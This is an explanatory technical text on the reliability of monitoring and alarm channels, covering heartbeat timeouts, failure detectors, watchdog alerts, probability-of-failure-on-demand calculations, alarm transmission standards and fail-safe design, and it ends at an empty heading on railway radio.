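The share of time a monitor is right does not measure how often it raises false alarms. Chen and colleagues compare two monitors that are both right 75% of the time. One repeatedly reports a working system as up for 12 units of time and then as failed for 4, while the other does so for 3 and 1. The second raises four times as many false alarms, which matters if each one wakes an engineer or stops a machine.

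### Choosing a timeout

Suppose the alarm program sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the network loses 1% of them independently, and delays are short enough to ignore. The monitor restarts its timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. With a timeout of 25 seconds, a false alarm requires the network to lose two heartbeats in a row, the ones due after 10 and 20 seconds. There are 8,640 heartbeats in a day, so if a false alarm takes *n* consecutive losses,

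false alarms per day ≈ 8,640 × 0.01ⁿ

(The exact figure is 1% lower, because a new run of losses can start only after a heartbeat that arrived.)

| Timeout | Consecutive losses needed | False alarms | Usual detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 1 | 86 a day | 5 to 15 s |
| 25 s | 2 | 0.86 a day | 15 to 25 s |
| 35 s | 3 | One in 116 days | 25 to 35 s |
| 45 s | 4 | One in 32 years | 35 to 45 s |

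Each extra 10 seconds of waiting makes false alarms 100 times rarer. The detection time is a range because it depends on when the program dies. If it dies just after sending a heartbeat, the monitor waits the full timeout, and if it dies just before the next heartbeat is due, almost 10 seconds of the timeout have already passed.

A false alarm with the 25-second timeout usually lasts 5 seconds, until the next heartbeat arrives. The monitor is wrong for only about 4 seconds a day, or 0.005% of the time, but false alarms still interrupt someone almost every day. Polling would cause more of them. If the network loses 1% of messages in each direction, about 2% of polls fail, and the 25-second timeout gives 3.4 false alarms a day.

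With the 35-second timeout, someone who starts a long job at a random moment might expect an average of 58 days until the next false alarm, half the usual gap. The average is actually 116 days, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Chen and colleagues give the general formula. If *E* is the average length of the periods without a mistake and *V* is their variance, then

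average time left = (1 + *V*/*E*²) × *E*/2

If false alarms occur at random, *V* is about *E*², so the time left is about *E*. It is *E*/2 only if they come at perfectly regular intervals.

The simple timer has two weaknesses that show up when delays vary a lot. An unusually fast heartbeat starts the timer early, which makes the next heartbeat more likely to look late. And if the last heartbeat before a crash is very slow, the timer starts late, so detection can take as long as the timeout plus the longest delay on the network. Chen and colleagues avoid both problems with fixed deadlines. At a set time *d* after each heartbeat was due to leave, the monitor checks whether that heartbeat or a later one has arrived. If *h* is the interval between heartbeats, then

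detection time ≤ *d* + *h*

however the network behaves. They prove that no other detector with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time is right more of the time. The method needs synchronised clocks, but a variant estimates the expected arrival times from past heartbeats instead.

In the paper's worked example, the monitor must detect a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. The procedure gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and a *d* of 20.03 seconds.

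The interval is 9.97 seconds rather than 10 so that a third heartbeat has a chance to arrive before each deadline. With only two, there would be a false alarm almost every day. If the interval were exactly 10 seconds, *d* would be 20 seconds, and the third heartbeat would leave at the deadline itself. At 9.97 seconds, it leaves 0.09 seconds before the deadline, which is usually enough time to arrive.

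The procedure also has a version for networks where engineers know only the loss rate and the mean and variance of the delay. Using this version makes little difference in this example, since its formula gives an interval of about 9.95 seconds.

### When losses come in bursts

These calculations assume that the network loses each heartbeat independently of the others. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that this holds in practice only if heartbeats are sent far enough apart, and that how far depends on the system.

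Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats, but each lost heartbeat has an 80% chance of being followed by another loss. About 17 bursts of losses then begin each day, and

false alarms per day = 17.3 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

The 25-second timeout now gives about 14 false alarms a day, and the 35-second timeout gives 11 a day instead of one in 116 days. To get back to roughly one in 116 days, the engineer would need a timeout of 355 seconds. False alarms also last longer. With the 25-second timeout, they average 45 seconds instead of 5.

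Real losses can be even more concentrated. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which a computer in Switzerland sent about ten heartbeats per second to one in Japan for a week. The network lost 0.4% of nearly six million heartbeats, but it lost them in only 814 bursts, averaging 28 heartbeats each. The five longest lasted from about 51 seconds to almost two minutes.

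On that link, a monitor with a 10-second heartbeat and a 35-second timeout would have raised at least five false alarms in a week. For the same loss rate, the formula for independent losses predicts one false alarm in about five years. A single link in 2004 is weak evidence of how often other networks fail, but an engineer can repeat the comparison with any network's log.

Sending heartbeats more often doesn't prevent false alarms when an interruption lasts longer than the timeout. With one heartbeat per second, a 35-second timeout can tolerate 34 consecutive losses, but a 51-second interruption still triggers a false alarm. A longer timeout or a second route for the heartbeats can prevent this.

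Hayashibara and colleagues report an argument that, unless bandwidth is limited, the heartbeat interval should roughly equal the average transmission time, because a much shorter interval would barely speed up detection and a much longer one would account for most of the detection time. With a transmission time of 0.02 seconds, this would mean 50 heartbeats per second, far more than a monitor needs if it has 30 seconds to react. Heartbeats sent so close together would also be more likely to be lost together.

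Sotoma and Madeira (2003), in *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts*, extended the analysis of Chen and colleagues to bursts of lost heartbeats. Their model counts how many heartbeats in a row have just been lost. For each count, it uses the lengths of past bursts to estimate the probability that the next heartbeat will also be lost. Tracking up to 10 consecutive losses takes only 11 states, while distinguishing every pattern of the last 10 heartbeats would take 1,024. In simulations, their model worked better than the original when losses came in bursts and about equally well when they didn't. It can only extrapolate for bursts longer than any it has recorded.

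### A level of suspicion

A timeout gives a yes-or-no judgment about whether a component has failed, but how long it should wait depends on the action that follows. Logging a warning after 15 seconds of silence does little harm, while shutting down a plant after 15 seconds may do a great deal. Hayashibara and colleagues therefore designed a detector that reports a continuous level of suspicion, called φ, and lets each application choose its own threshold. They call it an accrual detector because the level rises for as long as the silence lasts.

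The detector records the gaps between recent heartbeats and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to them. If *P*(*t*) is the probability under this curve that a gap lasts longer than *t*, and *t* is the time since the last heartbeat, then

φ = −log₁₀ *P*(*t*)

A φ of 1 should mean a 10% chance that the sender is alive and its heartbeat is late, and each increase of 1 in φ should divide that chance by 10. If the gaps between heartbeats average 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, φ reaches 1 after 11.3 seconds of silence, 2 after 12.3 seconds and 3 after 13.1 seconds.

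Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master computer that hands out jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, the master stops sending new jobs to a silent worker, which does almost no harm if the worker has not failed. At a moderate level, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high level it removes the worker from its list.

The probabilities are unreliable when the network loses heartbeats. Suppose it loses 1% of them in the 10-second example. About one gap in 100 is then around 20 seconds long, which raises the average gap to 10.1 seconds and the standard deviation to 1.4 seconds. After 18 seconds of silence, φ is about 8, which should mean that a gap this long has a one in 100 million chance of occurring. The actual chance is about one in 100, because a single lost heartbeat is enough to cause it.

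The experiment between Switzerland and Japan showed the same effect. False alarms became much rarer as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2, and again between 8 and 12, where single lost heartbeats stopped triggering them. It is therefore safer to treat φ as a scale, with thresholds chosen from the network's own record, than as a probability.

In the same experiment, the φ detector and the one by Chen and colleagues performed about equally well. The φ detector was slightly better when it had to be fast, and Chen's was slightly better when it had to avoid mistakes. The main advantage of φ is that one monitor can serve several applications with different needs.

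Any detector that learns from recent heartbeats can adapt to a fault. If a failing program sends its heartbeats a little later each hour, the gap the detector expects grows too, and the suspicion level stays low. A fixed upper limit on the gap would catch this.

### A heartbeat from a program that has stopped working

A heartbeat does not prove that the sender is working, just as a missing one does not prove that it is dead.

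Many programs run several threads, or sequences of instructions, side by side. Programmers often give the heartbeat its own thread so that a long calculation doesn't delay it, but the heartbeat then continues even if the main thread gets stuck. FirstEnergy's alarm program froze on a single event but kept running, so with a separate heartbeat thread it could have sent normal heartbeats all afternoon.

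The simplest remedy is to send the heartbeat from the main thread after each completed job. This ties the heartbeat to progress, but the timeout then has to be longer than any job can legitimately take. If some jobs take a minute, a 35-second timeout will raise a false alarm during each of them.

A progress counter avoids this. The separate thread continues to send the heartbeats, and each heartbeat includes the number of events that the main thread has finished and the number still waiting:

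| Finished events | Waiting events | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Few | Normal operation |
| Increasing | More and more | The program is too slow |
| Unchanged | None | Nothing to do, or no data coming in |
| Unchanged | Some | The program is stuck |

At FirstEnergy, the first number would have stopped at 14:14 while the second kept growing. The counter has to count finished events, because a program stuck in an endless loop may repeat the same steps thousands of times a second, and a count of those steps would keep rising as if the program were working normally.

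The third row is still ambiguous. Feeding the program an artificial event every minute resolves the ambiguity, because the number of finished events must then rise at least once a minute if everything works.

### Test alarms from end to end

A heartbeat can also take a different route from the alarms and keep arriving after a fault has cut the alarms off. This is another gray failure, as Huang and colleagues use the term, and the remedy is to send a test alarm along the same path as the real ones.

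Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, checks measurements against rules and passes any resulting alerts to a companion program, Alertmanager, which notifies people. Many installations also have an alert called Watchdog, whose condition is always true, so it serves as a heartbeat. According to Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, this alert should reach a receiver at all times, and an external system should raise the alarm when it stops. The page lists a misconfigured Alertmanager, bad credentials, a wrong address and firewalls as possible causes of the stoppage.

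It's easy to set up a heartbeat without setting up anything to report when it stops. *Always Firing Alerts*, from the database company Yellowbrick, describes a Watchdog alert that goes to a "null receiver", which discards it to avoid unnecessary noise. An administrator can check the list of alerts for Watchdog, but with this setting alone, nothing outside the system is waiting for the alert, so nobody gets a message when it disappears.

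The test also has to reach the same destination as real alarms. Ironflow's *Alerts & Monitoring Scenarios*, from the documentation of a cloud platform, describes a Watchdog alert that goes to the outside service Healthchecks.io every minute. If the alerts stop, the service sends an email or text message. The platform's other notifications go to Slack, and the documentation lists several ways this last step can fail, such as an administrator deleting the Slack app or someone archiving or renaming the channel. The Watchdog alert would still reach Healthchecks.io in both cases, because it takes a different route after Alertmanager. A complete test would post a message in the Slack channel and check that it appeared there.

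An alert of this kind doesn't test the first part of the alerting pipeline, because a rule that is always true doesn't need any measurements. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* goes a little too far in recommending one as a test of the entire pipeline. Watchdog will still fire if the reactor's temperature sensor has slipped out of its pocket, or if someone has typed an alarm limit of 3500 °C instead of 350 °C. Testing the first part of the pipeline requires an artificial input, such as a simulated reading of 360 °C that should set off the real temperature rule.

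Operators need to know when an alarm is a test, or they may shut down a healthy reactor. But the software should treat a test alarm like a real one for as long as possible, since any special handling leaves part of the real alarm's path untested.

### Who watches the watcher

If the monitor crashes, heartbeats may keep arriving at a machine that no longer checks them. The alarm program can then also fail unnoticed. A second monitor can watch the first, but it helps only if it is outside the first monitor's failure domain, the set of parts that a single fault can disable together. FirstEnergy's backup server was inside the main server's failure domain because it took over the stalled program.

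How far away the second monitor has to be depends on the fault. *Alertmanager Watchdog monitoring with Nagios passive checks* (Daems, 2020) uses Nagios, a separate monitoring program, to receive the Watchdog alert from a cluster of machines. In a passive check, Nagios receives results from other programs instead of collecting them itself. Using different software protects against a bug in Prometheus or Alertmanager, but a power failure can still stop both monitors if Nagios runs in the same building. PromLabs also mentions that an organisation's entire network may lose its internet connection. An outside service would detect this, while a second monitor on the same network might detect it but be unable to send an alert.

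The second monitor can fail too, and so can a third added to watch it. Two monitors can instead watch each other. If either fails, the other reports it, and only a failure of both at about the same time goes unnoticed. If the link between them breaks, each reports that the other has failed. The person who receives both reports can tell that both monitors are running, since each has just sent a message.

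The last step, in which the outside monitor notifies a person, remains untested during normal operation. A service like Healthchecks.io sends no notification as long as the Watchdog alert keeps arriving, so a wrong phone number in its settings could go unnoticed for years. Operators can test this step by switching off the Watchdog alert and timing how long the right phone takes to ring.

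## The chance that a monitor is dead when it is needed

A test that makes the right phone ring shows that the alarm channel works today. If a hidden fault occurs tomorrow, the channel stays dead until the next test. The chance that the channel is dead in an emergency depends mainly on how often such faults happen and how long they last.

### One channel between two tests

Suppose the reactor's alarm channel suffers dangerous undetected failures at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one in eleven years, and someone tests it every *T* hours. Suppose also that the test finds every fault and that repairs take no time. Right after a test, the channel works. After *t* hours, the chance that it has died is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* while that product is small. The chance climbs from zero to λ*T*, drops back to zero at the test, and starts climbing again, so a graph of it looks like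 the teeth of a saw. NTNU, a Norwegian university, averages the curve over one test interval, which here gives half the peak:

PFD = (1/*T*) ∫ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2, with the integral running from 0 to *T*

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. The middle column of the SIL table gives its average. IEC 61508, as quoted by the German research group RVS, defines this average as the "mean unavailability" of the system, which is the average share of time during which the channel is dead.

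| Time between tests | Average PFD | Chance of a dead channel just before a test | SIL band of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.044 | 0.088 | SIL 1 |
| 1 month | 0.0037 | 0.0073 | SIL 2 |
| 1 week | 0.00084 | 0.0017 | SIL 3 |
| 1 day | 0.00012 | 0.00024 | SIL 3 |

Testing weekly instead of yearly makes the same hardware 52 times less likely to be dead when it is needed. The exact average for yearly tests is slightly lower, at 0.043, because λ*t* overstates the chance of failure. The last column is only for comparison, because the bands apply to whole safety functions.

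HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives two conditions for using this formula. Repairs must be short compared with the test interval, and demands must occur at most once a year and at most twice as often as the tests.

### Faults that report themselves

If a channel reports its own failure, for example because its heartbeats stop, the fault lasts only until someone repairs it. If the repair is finished 8 hours after the failure, the channel is dead for λ × 8 = 0.00008 of the time, about a tenth of the figure for weekly tests.

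Few channels report all their faults, however. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* sorts failures into dangerous and safe ones, and each of these into detected and undetected. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. If λ now stands for all dangerous failures, *C* for the coverage and *R* for the repair time, then

PFD = (1 − *C*)λ*T*/2 + λ*R*

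This is a rearranged form of the single-channel formula in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). Every dangerous failure costs the repair time, and the undetected ones also cost half a test interval. With yearly tests and 8-hour repairs:

| Diagnostic coverage | PFD | Share of the PFD due to waiting for a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.044 | Almost all |
| 60% | 0.018 | Almost all |
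| 90% | 0.0045 | 98% |
| 99% | 0.00052 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.00008 | None |

Even at 99% coverage, most of the risk comes from the 1% of failures that stay hidden, because they last for half a year on average. Halving the repair time would lower the PFD by only 8%.

The coverage figure itself can also be too high, as with two converters stuck at the same reading.

### Tests that find only some faults

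A scheduled test can miss faults too. For example, a simulated reading of 360 °C tests the alarm logic and the phone but not the sensor. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) says that assuming a test reveals every hidden fault is overly optimistic for many applications. A full test might require pushing the process out of its normal range, which is often impractical or dangerous.

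Faults that the test can't find accumulate until someone replaces the equipment. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* therefore splits the formula in two. If the test finds a share *c* of the hidden faults and the equipment stays in service for *L* hours,

PFD = *c*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*L*/2

If the weekly test finds 90% of faults and the channel stays in service for 15 years, the first term is 0.00076 and the second is 0.066. This puts the channel, which looked fit for SIL 3, in the SIL 1 band. Testing it every day would barely help, because that would reduce only the first term.

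An occasional full test greatly reduces the PFD. If the plant keeps the weekly test and adds a full one at each yearly shutdown, *L* falls from 15 years to one and the PFD falls to 0.0051.

### What a second channel buys

A plant can also install a second channel, so that the alarm gets through if either one works. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are dead *t* hours after a test is (λ*t*)², and the average over the interval is

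PFD = (λ*T*)²/3

With yearly tests, the average chance that both channels are dead is 0.0026. Squaring the single channel's average of 0.044 gives 0.0019, which is too low because both channels are least reliable at the same time, just before the test.

Some faults kill both channels at once. A flood can reach both cables, or a technician can make the same mistake on both on the same morning. The usual model puts a share β of each channel's failures into this common-cause group. exida, a company that assesses safety equipment, gives the formula for the pair:

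PFD = ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

With β = 0.1 and yearly tests, the first term is 0.0021 and the second is 0.0044, for a total of about 0.0065. The common-cause tenth of the failures contributes two thirds of the risk. A third channel hardly changes the second term:

| Channels, tested yearly | PFD if all failures are independent | PFD with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0065 |
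| 3 | 0.00017 | 0.0045 |

Adding more channels can't bring the PFD below 0.0044. A single channel with a complete test every 54 days also reaches 0.0065, so before buying a second channel, it makes sense to check whether the plant could test the first one more often.

Staggering the tests also lowers the PFD of the pair, with no extra scheduled tests. If the plant tests one channel in January and the other in July, and anyone who finds a dead channel immediately checks the other, a common-cause fault stays hidden for at most six months. The PFD then falls from 0.0065 to about 0.0035.

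It's easy to overlook what two channels share. exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* mentions backup controllers that sit in the same chassis as the main ones and share its backplane, the circuit board that connects them. FirstEnergy's two servers had more in common than these controllers do.

The value of 0.1 for β is an assumption. Double failures are usually too rare at a single plant to estimate β from its own records. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on common cause failures, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975. In a project for the petroleum industry, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) used operating experience to produce beta factors and checklists for particular kinds of equipment, published in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. A designer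 would do better to start from data like these than from a round number.

### A good monitor on a poor channel

Channel failures also limit what a better monitor can achieve. Suppose a monitor recognises 95% of dangerous events, whether it is a camera that looks for leaks or an AI model that reads another model's transcripts. If its alerts travel over a channel that is dead 4.4% of the time, the share of events that produce a delivered warning is

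0.95 × (1 − 0.044) = 0.91

so it misses 9% of events instead of 5%.

| Share of events the monitor recognises | Delivered, channel tested yearly | Delivered, channel tested weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.1% | 89.9% |
| 95% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| 99% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| 100% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

If the channel is tested yearly, even a perfect monitor delivers fewer than 96% of its warnings. With weekly tests, a monitor that recognises 95% of events delivers warnings for 94.9% of all events. To match that with yearly tests, a monitor would have to recognise 99.3% of events. Cutting a monitor's misses from 5% to 0.7% is usually hard, whereas a weekly test alarm takes a few minutes.

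A developer can't detect this loss by testing the monitor alone. If they run recorded events through it and count how many it flags, it will score 95% whether or not its alerts reach anyone.

### When the emergency disables the channel

An emergency can cause faults in the channel that reports it, though the discussion so far has treated the two as unrelated. A fire can burn through the alarm cable, and an accident that trips many alarms can fill the queue ahead of the one that matters.

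The definition that RVS quotes does include failures that a demand itself causes, but λ*T*/2 leaves them out. If *d* is the chance that the emergency disables a working channel before the alarm gets through, then

chance of a dead channel = λ*T*/2 + (1 − λ*T*/2)*d*

When *d* = 0.1, the chance that the monitor is dead when needed is 0.14 with yearly tests and 0.10 with weekly tests. The 95% monitor then delivers 82% and 85% of its warnings, respectively, and no test schedule can raise this above 85.5%.

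The channel's uptime record would barely reflect this problem. Suppose a fire happens once in 50 years, one fire in ten burns through the cable before the alarm gets out, and the repair takes a week. These failures would add only about 0.00004 to the share of time the channel is dead.

Power is a shared weakness because a fire can easily cut a building's electricity. FIA's *Guidance on fire alarm routing connections to an ARC and relevant standards* (2023), from the British fire industry's trade association, warns that in a local outage, internet equipment without proper standby power may drop the connection to the alarm receiving centre (ARC), whose staff pass alarms on to the fire service. The US code, NFPA 72, requires 24 hours of standby power, or 8 if the authorities accept a risk analysis. According to Security Sales & Integration's *Inside the 2025 Edition of NFPA 72, Part 5* (2025),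 the newest edition explicitly applies this requirement to all shared communications equipment on the premises, because of concern about the boxes that replace old telephone lines.

Overload is harder to prevent with a simple rule. The US code text in an NFPA (2022) committee paper lets up to 512 fire alarm systems share one receiving unit, and more if a spare unit can take over within 30 seconds. It requires the receiving station to record and display at least one alarm every 10 seconds, and to display each alarm within 90 seconds of its start. If an earthquake set off all 512 systems at once, a station working at the minimum rate would need 85 minutes to display them. Real receivers are presumably much faster than the minimum, but a monthly test with one alarm wouldn't show whether they are fast enough. A more useful test would send a burst of alarms with the mains power switched off.

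A missing acknowledgment can at least reveal the failure when it happens. FIA describes a European rule under which the receiving centre must acknowledge each fire alarm, and the panel shows a fault if no acknowledgment arrives. Someone in the building who sees the fault can then phone the fire service, but at night the building may be empty.

### How soon a lost link must be reported

Fire and intruder alarms usually reach a receiving centre over telephone, mobile or internet links that the building's owner doesn't control. The rules for these links limit how long a failure may go unreported, and that time is part of *R* in the formulas above.

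The European standard EN 50136-1 sorts single-path systems into categories SP1 to SP6 and dual-path systems into DP1 to DP4. The limits below come from *Aufschaltung von Brandmeldeanlagen*, a guide by the German security-industry association BHE.

| Category | Longest time until a failure of the whole system is reported | Minimum availability in any 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| SP1 | 32 days | None |
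| SP2 | 25 hours | None |
| SP3 | 30 minutes | None |
| SP4 | 3 minutes | 97% |
| SP5 | 90 seconds | 99% |
| SP6 | 20 seconds | 99.8% |
| DP1 | 50 hours | None |
| DP2 | 60 minutes | 99% |
| DP3 | 6 minutes | 99.8% |
| DP4 | 3 minutes | 99.8% |

For a link with λ = 10⁻⁵ and 8-hour repairs, the worst-case PFD is 0.0078 under SP1, 0.00033 under SP2 and 0.000085 under SP3. Reporting limits stricter than SP3's barely reduce the PFD from random faults, because repairs already account for nearly all the downtime. Stricter limits do help against burglars, who may cut the line just before breaking in, because the police can still arrive in time if the cut is reported after 20 seconds but not after 25 hours.

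A link that takes 8 hours to repair can fail every 167 days on average, about 25 times as often as the link in the example, and still achieve 99.8% availability.

National rules decide which category a building needs. Germany requires at least SP6 or DP3 for fire alarms, according to BHE. Euro Security's *Alarm transmission in fire alarm systems* (2026) adds that the provider of a DP3 link must demonstrate the 99.8% and keep the records for several years. In Britain, a revised code of practice took effect in April 2025. Its limits for a total loss of transmission are 3 minutes in systems that protect life and 31 minutes in systems that protect property, according to FIA's *Guide to the changes in BS 5839-1:2025* (2025) and IET's *Key changes to BS 5839-1:2025*. Under the code, technicians also check the signals to the receiving centre at each service visit, roughly every six months, which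 can expose faults that the automatic supervision misses.

In the United States, NFPA's committee draft for the 2025 edition allows 60 minutes to report the failure of a single path, or 6 hours for each path when there are several. The review in Security Sales & Integration describes the changes to the relevant chapter and mentions none to these limits, so they probably still apply.

Allowing six hours to detect a failure in a pair of paths, compared with 60 minutes for a single path, is reasonable if the two paths really are separate. With 8-hour repairs, a single path is dead for up to 9 hours per failure, which gives a PFD of 0.00009. Each path of a pair is dead for up to 14 hours per failure. If a tenth of failures hit both paths, the pair has a PFD of about 0.000014, six times better than the single path. If every failure hits both, the pair's PFD is 0.00014, which is worse than the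 single path's.

NFPA's text therefore requires that no single fault disable more than one path. This is easy to get wrong. In one building FIA describes, the telephone line runs over the internet and the other alarm path uses the same local network, so one faulty device cuts off both.

FIA also says that two paths, each available 96% of the time, can together meet a 98% requirement. If the paths failed independently, at least one would be available 99.84% of the time, so the requirement could still be met if about half of each path's downtime overlapped with the other's.

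Even two separate paths lose their advantage if one stays dead for long. According to a catalogue summary of CENELEC's *EN 50136-1:2012/A1:2018* (2018), an amendment to the European standard, the parties may agree to delay the report of a single failed path by up to 96 hours. During that time, the building depends on one path, and the receiving centre may not know it.

Little public data seems to exist on how often real alarms fail to get through. FIA lists problems such as firewall changes, equipment upgrades, unplugged network cables and cheap domestic switches, but gives no rates. The amended European standard requires providers to share availability and fault records with installers, insurers and certifiers, so a good deal of data must be held privately. These records probably understate the problem too, because automatic supervision can log only the failures it detects.

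### Failure rates for software

The formula λ*T*/2 suits a resistor, which works until it breaks at a random moment. A software bug is present from the start and causes a failure only when a particular input or timing triggers it, so a program can pass the same weekly test for years and still fail in its first real emergency.

RVS's *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* therefore models the software in a safety function differently, giving each demand the same probability *p* of failure, however many demands came before and however long the program has been running. Test intervals and repair times no longer matter in this model. The model is partly compatible with itemis's view that nobody can meaningfully put a probability on systematic faults, despite the apparent conflict, because *p* describes the program together with the mix of demands it meets. If the mix changes,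 *p* changes too, even if the code stays the same.

Measuring a small *p* takes many demands. If a program handles *n* demands without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below a limit *L* only if (1 − *L*)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Claimed limit for *p* | Demands needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

At one real emergency a year, gathering the evidence for the first row would take three centuries. Running time in ordinary service is no better evidence. GE Energy claimed that its alarm software had run for three million hours without a failure before the 2003 blackout. At the same confidence, that record supports a failure rate of at most about 10⁻⁶ per hour, and only if future conditions resemble past ones.

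Duplication doesn't protect against software bugs if both channels run the same program. For a bug that the same input triggers in both, β is 1. If the program fails on 1% of demands, the pair with a hardware PFD of 0.0065 has a total PFD of about 0.0165. Most of that comes from software, and adding a third copy wouldn't reduce the software part. Programs written by two separate teams share fewer bugs, but both can still contain the same mistake from the specification.

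Simulating emergencies is the practical way to collect enough demands. At one per minute, 2,995 simulated emergencies take about 50 hours, which is short enough to repeat the test even if developers update the program every week. The result is weak evidence about emergencies unlike the simulated ones, so the simulations should include the bursts of alarms, slow networks and missing data that a real emergency would bring.

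## What a system does when the signal is lost

Even a well-tested channel sometimes fails, so designers have to decide in advance what a machine will do when its signal stops. Most designs use one of five responses, or several in turn.

| Response | Where it fits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | A saw, a press or a heater, which is harmless when it is off | A sudden stop can damage the machine or strand people |
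| Hold the last value | Short gaps in a slowly changing signal | The value gets older, and nobody may notice |
| Degrade in steps | A machine that can run more slowly or with fewer functions | Engineers have to test every reduced mode |
| Continue on local authority | A machine that already knows how far it may safely go | A warning about a new danger can't reach it |
| Hand over to a person | A slow process, with someone who has other information | The person may be unprepared or may need the same lost signal |

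### Power to stay in the dangerous position

An engineer can build the reactor's steam valve so that it needs power to stay open. A spring pushes the valve shut, and compressed air holds it open against the spring. A small electric valve lets the air in while current flows through its coil, and that current passes through a relay that the safety controller must keep energised. If the power fails, a wire breaks, the air hose bursts or the controller drops its output, the spring closes the valve. Engineers call this design "de-energise to trip", where a trip is an automatic shutdown.

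The spring can't close the valve if the valve has jammed or the relay's contacts have welded together. A broken wire can also touch a live one and keep the coil powered. These faults stay hidden until someone tests the valve by trying to close it.

Some equipment should do nothing when it loses power. Some fire-extinguishing systems flood a computer room with carbon dioxide, which can kill anyone inside, so a broken wire must not release the gas. Such a system needs power to act, so a broken wire could also stop it from working in a fire. Its wiring therefore needs constant supervision, for example with an end-of-line resistor.

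"Fail open" and "fail closed" mean different things for valves and for software. A steam valve that shuts when it loses power fails closed, and a cooling valve that opens when it loses power fails open, but both are fail-safe. In software, a system fails open if it lets an action proceed when the check on that action is unavailable, and fails closed if it blocks it.

According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Response when canceling secure communication*, a drive that loses its safety messages replaces them with zeros by default. The zeros activate every enabled safety function, including the one that removes torque from the motor, and the machine may stop abruptly. The user can instead select a function called SS1, which slows the motor in a controlled way before removing torque.

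The right response to a lost signal can change while a machine is running. A Siemens manual for machine tools, *Interaction with other functions* (on ManualsLib), describes a delay between a communication failure and the shutdown that can give the machine time to pull the tool away from the workpiece. The machine can skip this delay if the operator has selected a speed limit meant to protect people.

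### Process safety time

A safe response must also finish before the harm occurs. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, which follows IEC 61508, defines process safety time as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would occur if the safety function did not act.

Suppose the reactor is at 300 °C when its steam valve sticks open. The temperature then rises by 10 °C per minute, and the vessel may burst at 400 °C, so the process safety time is 10 minutes. The shutdown system acts only at 350 °C, after five of those minutes have passed. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, separates this "time to trip" from the response time that remains. If the reactor heats by another 20 °C after the steam stops, the steam has to stop by 380 °C, which leaves the shutdown system three minutes to stop it.

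In a podcast, the safety consultancy Kenexis says the standard definition is only partly helpful for setting equipment requirements, and proposes specifying a "maximum equipment response time" instead. For the reactor, this maximum would be three minutes. If the shutdown system were designed to take the full ten minutes, it would meet its specification but the vessel would still burst.

The budget is then

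detection + decision + actuation < time left when the safety function has to act

All three terms must be worst-case values. The OPC Foundation's *safety function response time* runs from the moment a sensor responds until the machine reaches its safe state, and it allows for errors and failures in between. The detection term therefore includes the timeout, because the network may lose the message that signals the danger.

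### A person walking toward a robot

A robot without a cage has much less time to respond. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* lists the factors that determine this time: the robot's top speed, its braking time, the response time of the safety function, and a walking speed that machine-safety standards generally take as 1.6 metres per second. The other figures below are assumptions. A scanner watches the floor around the robot and sends its signal over the OPC UA Safety link from the earlier example, which can delay it by up to 210 ms.

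| Step | Time | Person walks | Robot moves toward the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects the person | 0.08 s | 0.13 m | 0.08 m |
| The message crosses the link | 0.21 s | 0.34 m | 0.21 m |
| The controller decides to stop | 0.01 s | 0.02 m | 0.01 m |
| The robot brakes from 1 m/s | 0.40 s | 0.64 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 0.70 s | 1.12 m | 0.50 m |

The robot and the person get 1.62 metres closer before the robot stops, so the scanner has to detect people at least that far away. If its zone extends 2 metres and the robot fails to stop, the two would meet at a combined speed of 1.6 + 1 = 2.6 metres per second after 0.77 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.70 seconds the safety function needs.

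An engineer might raise the link's watchdog time from 100 to 500 ms to reduce false alarms. By the link's formula, the worst-case delay then becomes 1.01 seconds, and the zone has to extend 3.7 metres instead of 1.62, which takes up more floor space.

The margin can also shrink with age. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden warns that some parts respond more slowly the longer they are in service, and recommends a design that still meets the process safety time at the end of its life. If wear lengthens the robot's braking time from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, the two get 2.04 metres closer, and the 2-metre zone is too small.

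A common rule of thumb leaves more margin. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time* recommends completing the response within half the process safety time because that time is uncertain. Under this rule, the robot's zone would have to extend 3.6 metres. The rule makes more sense for a chemical reaction, whose speed may be hard to predict, than for a walking person.

### Lost radio on a European railway

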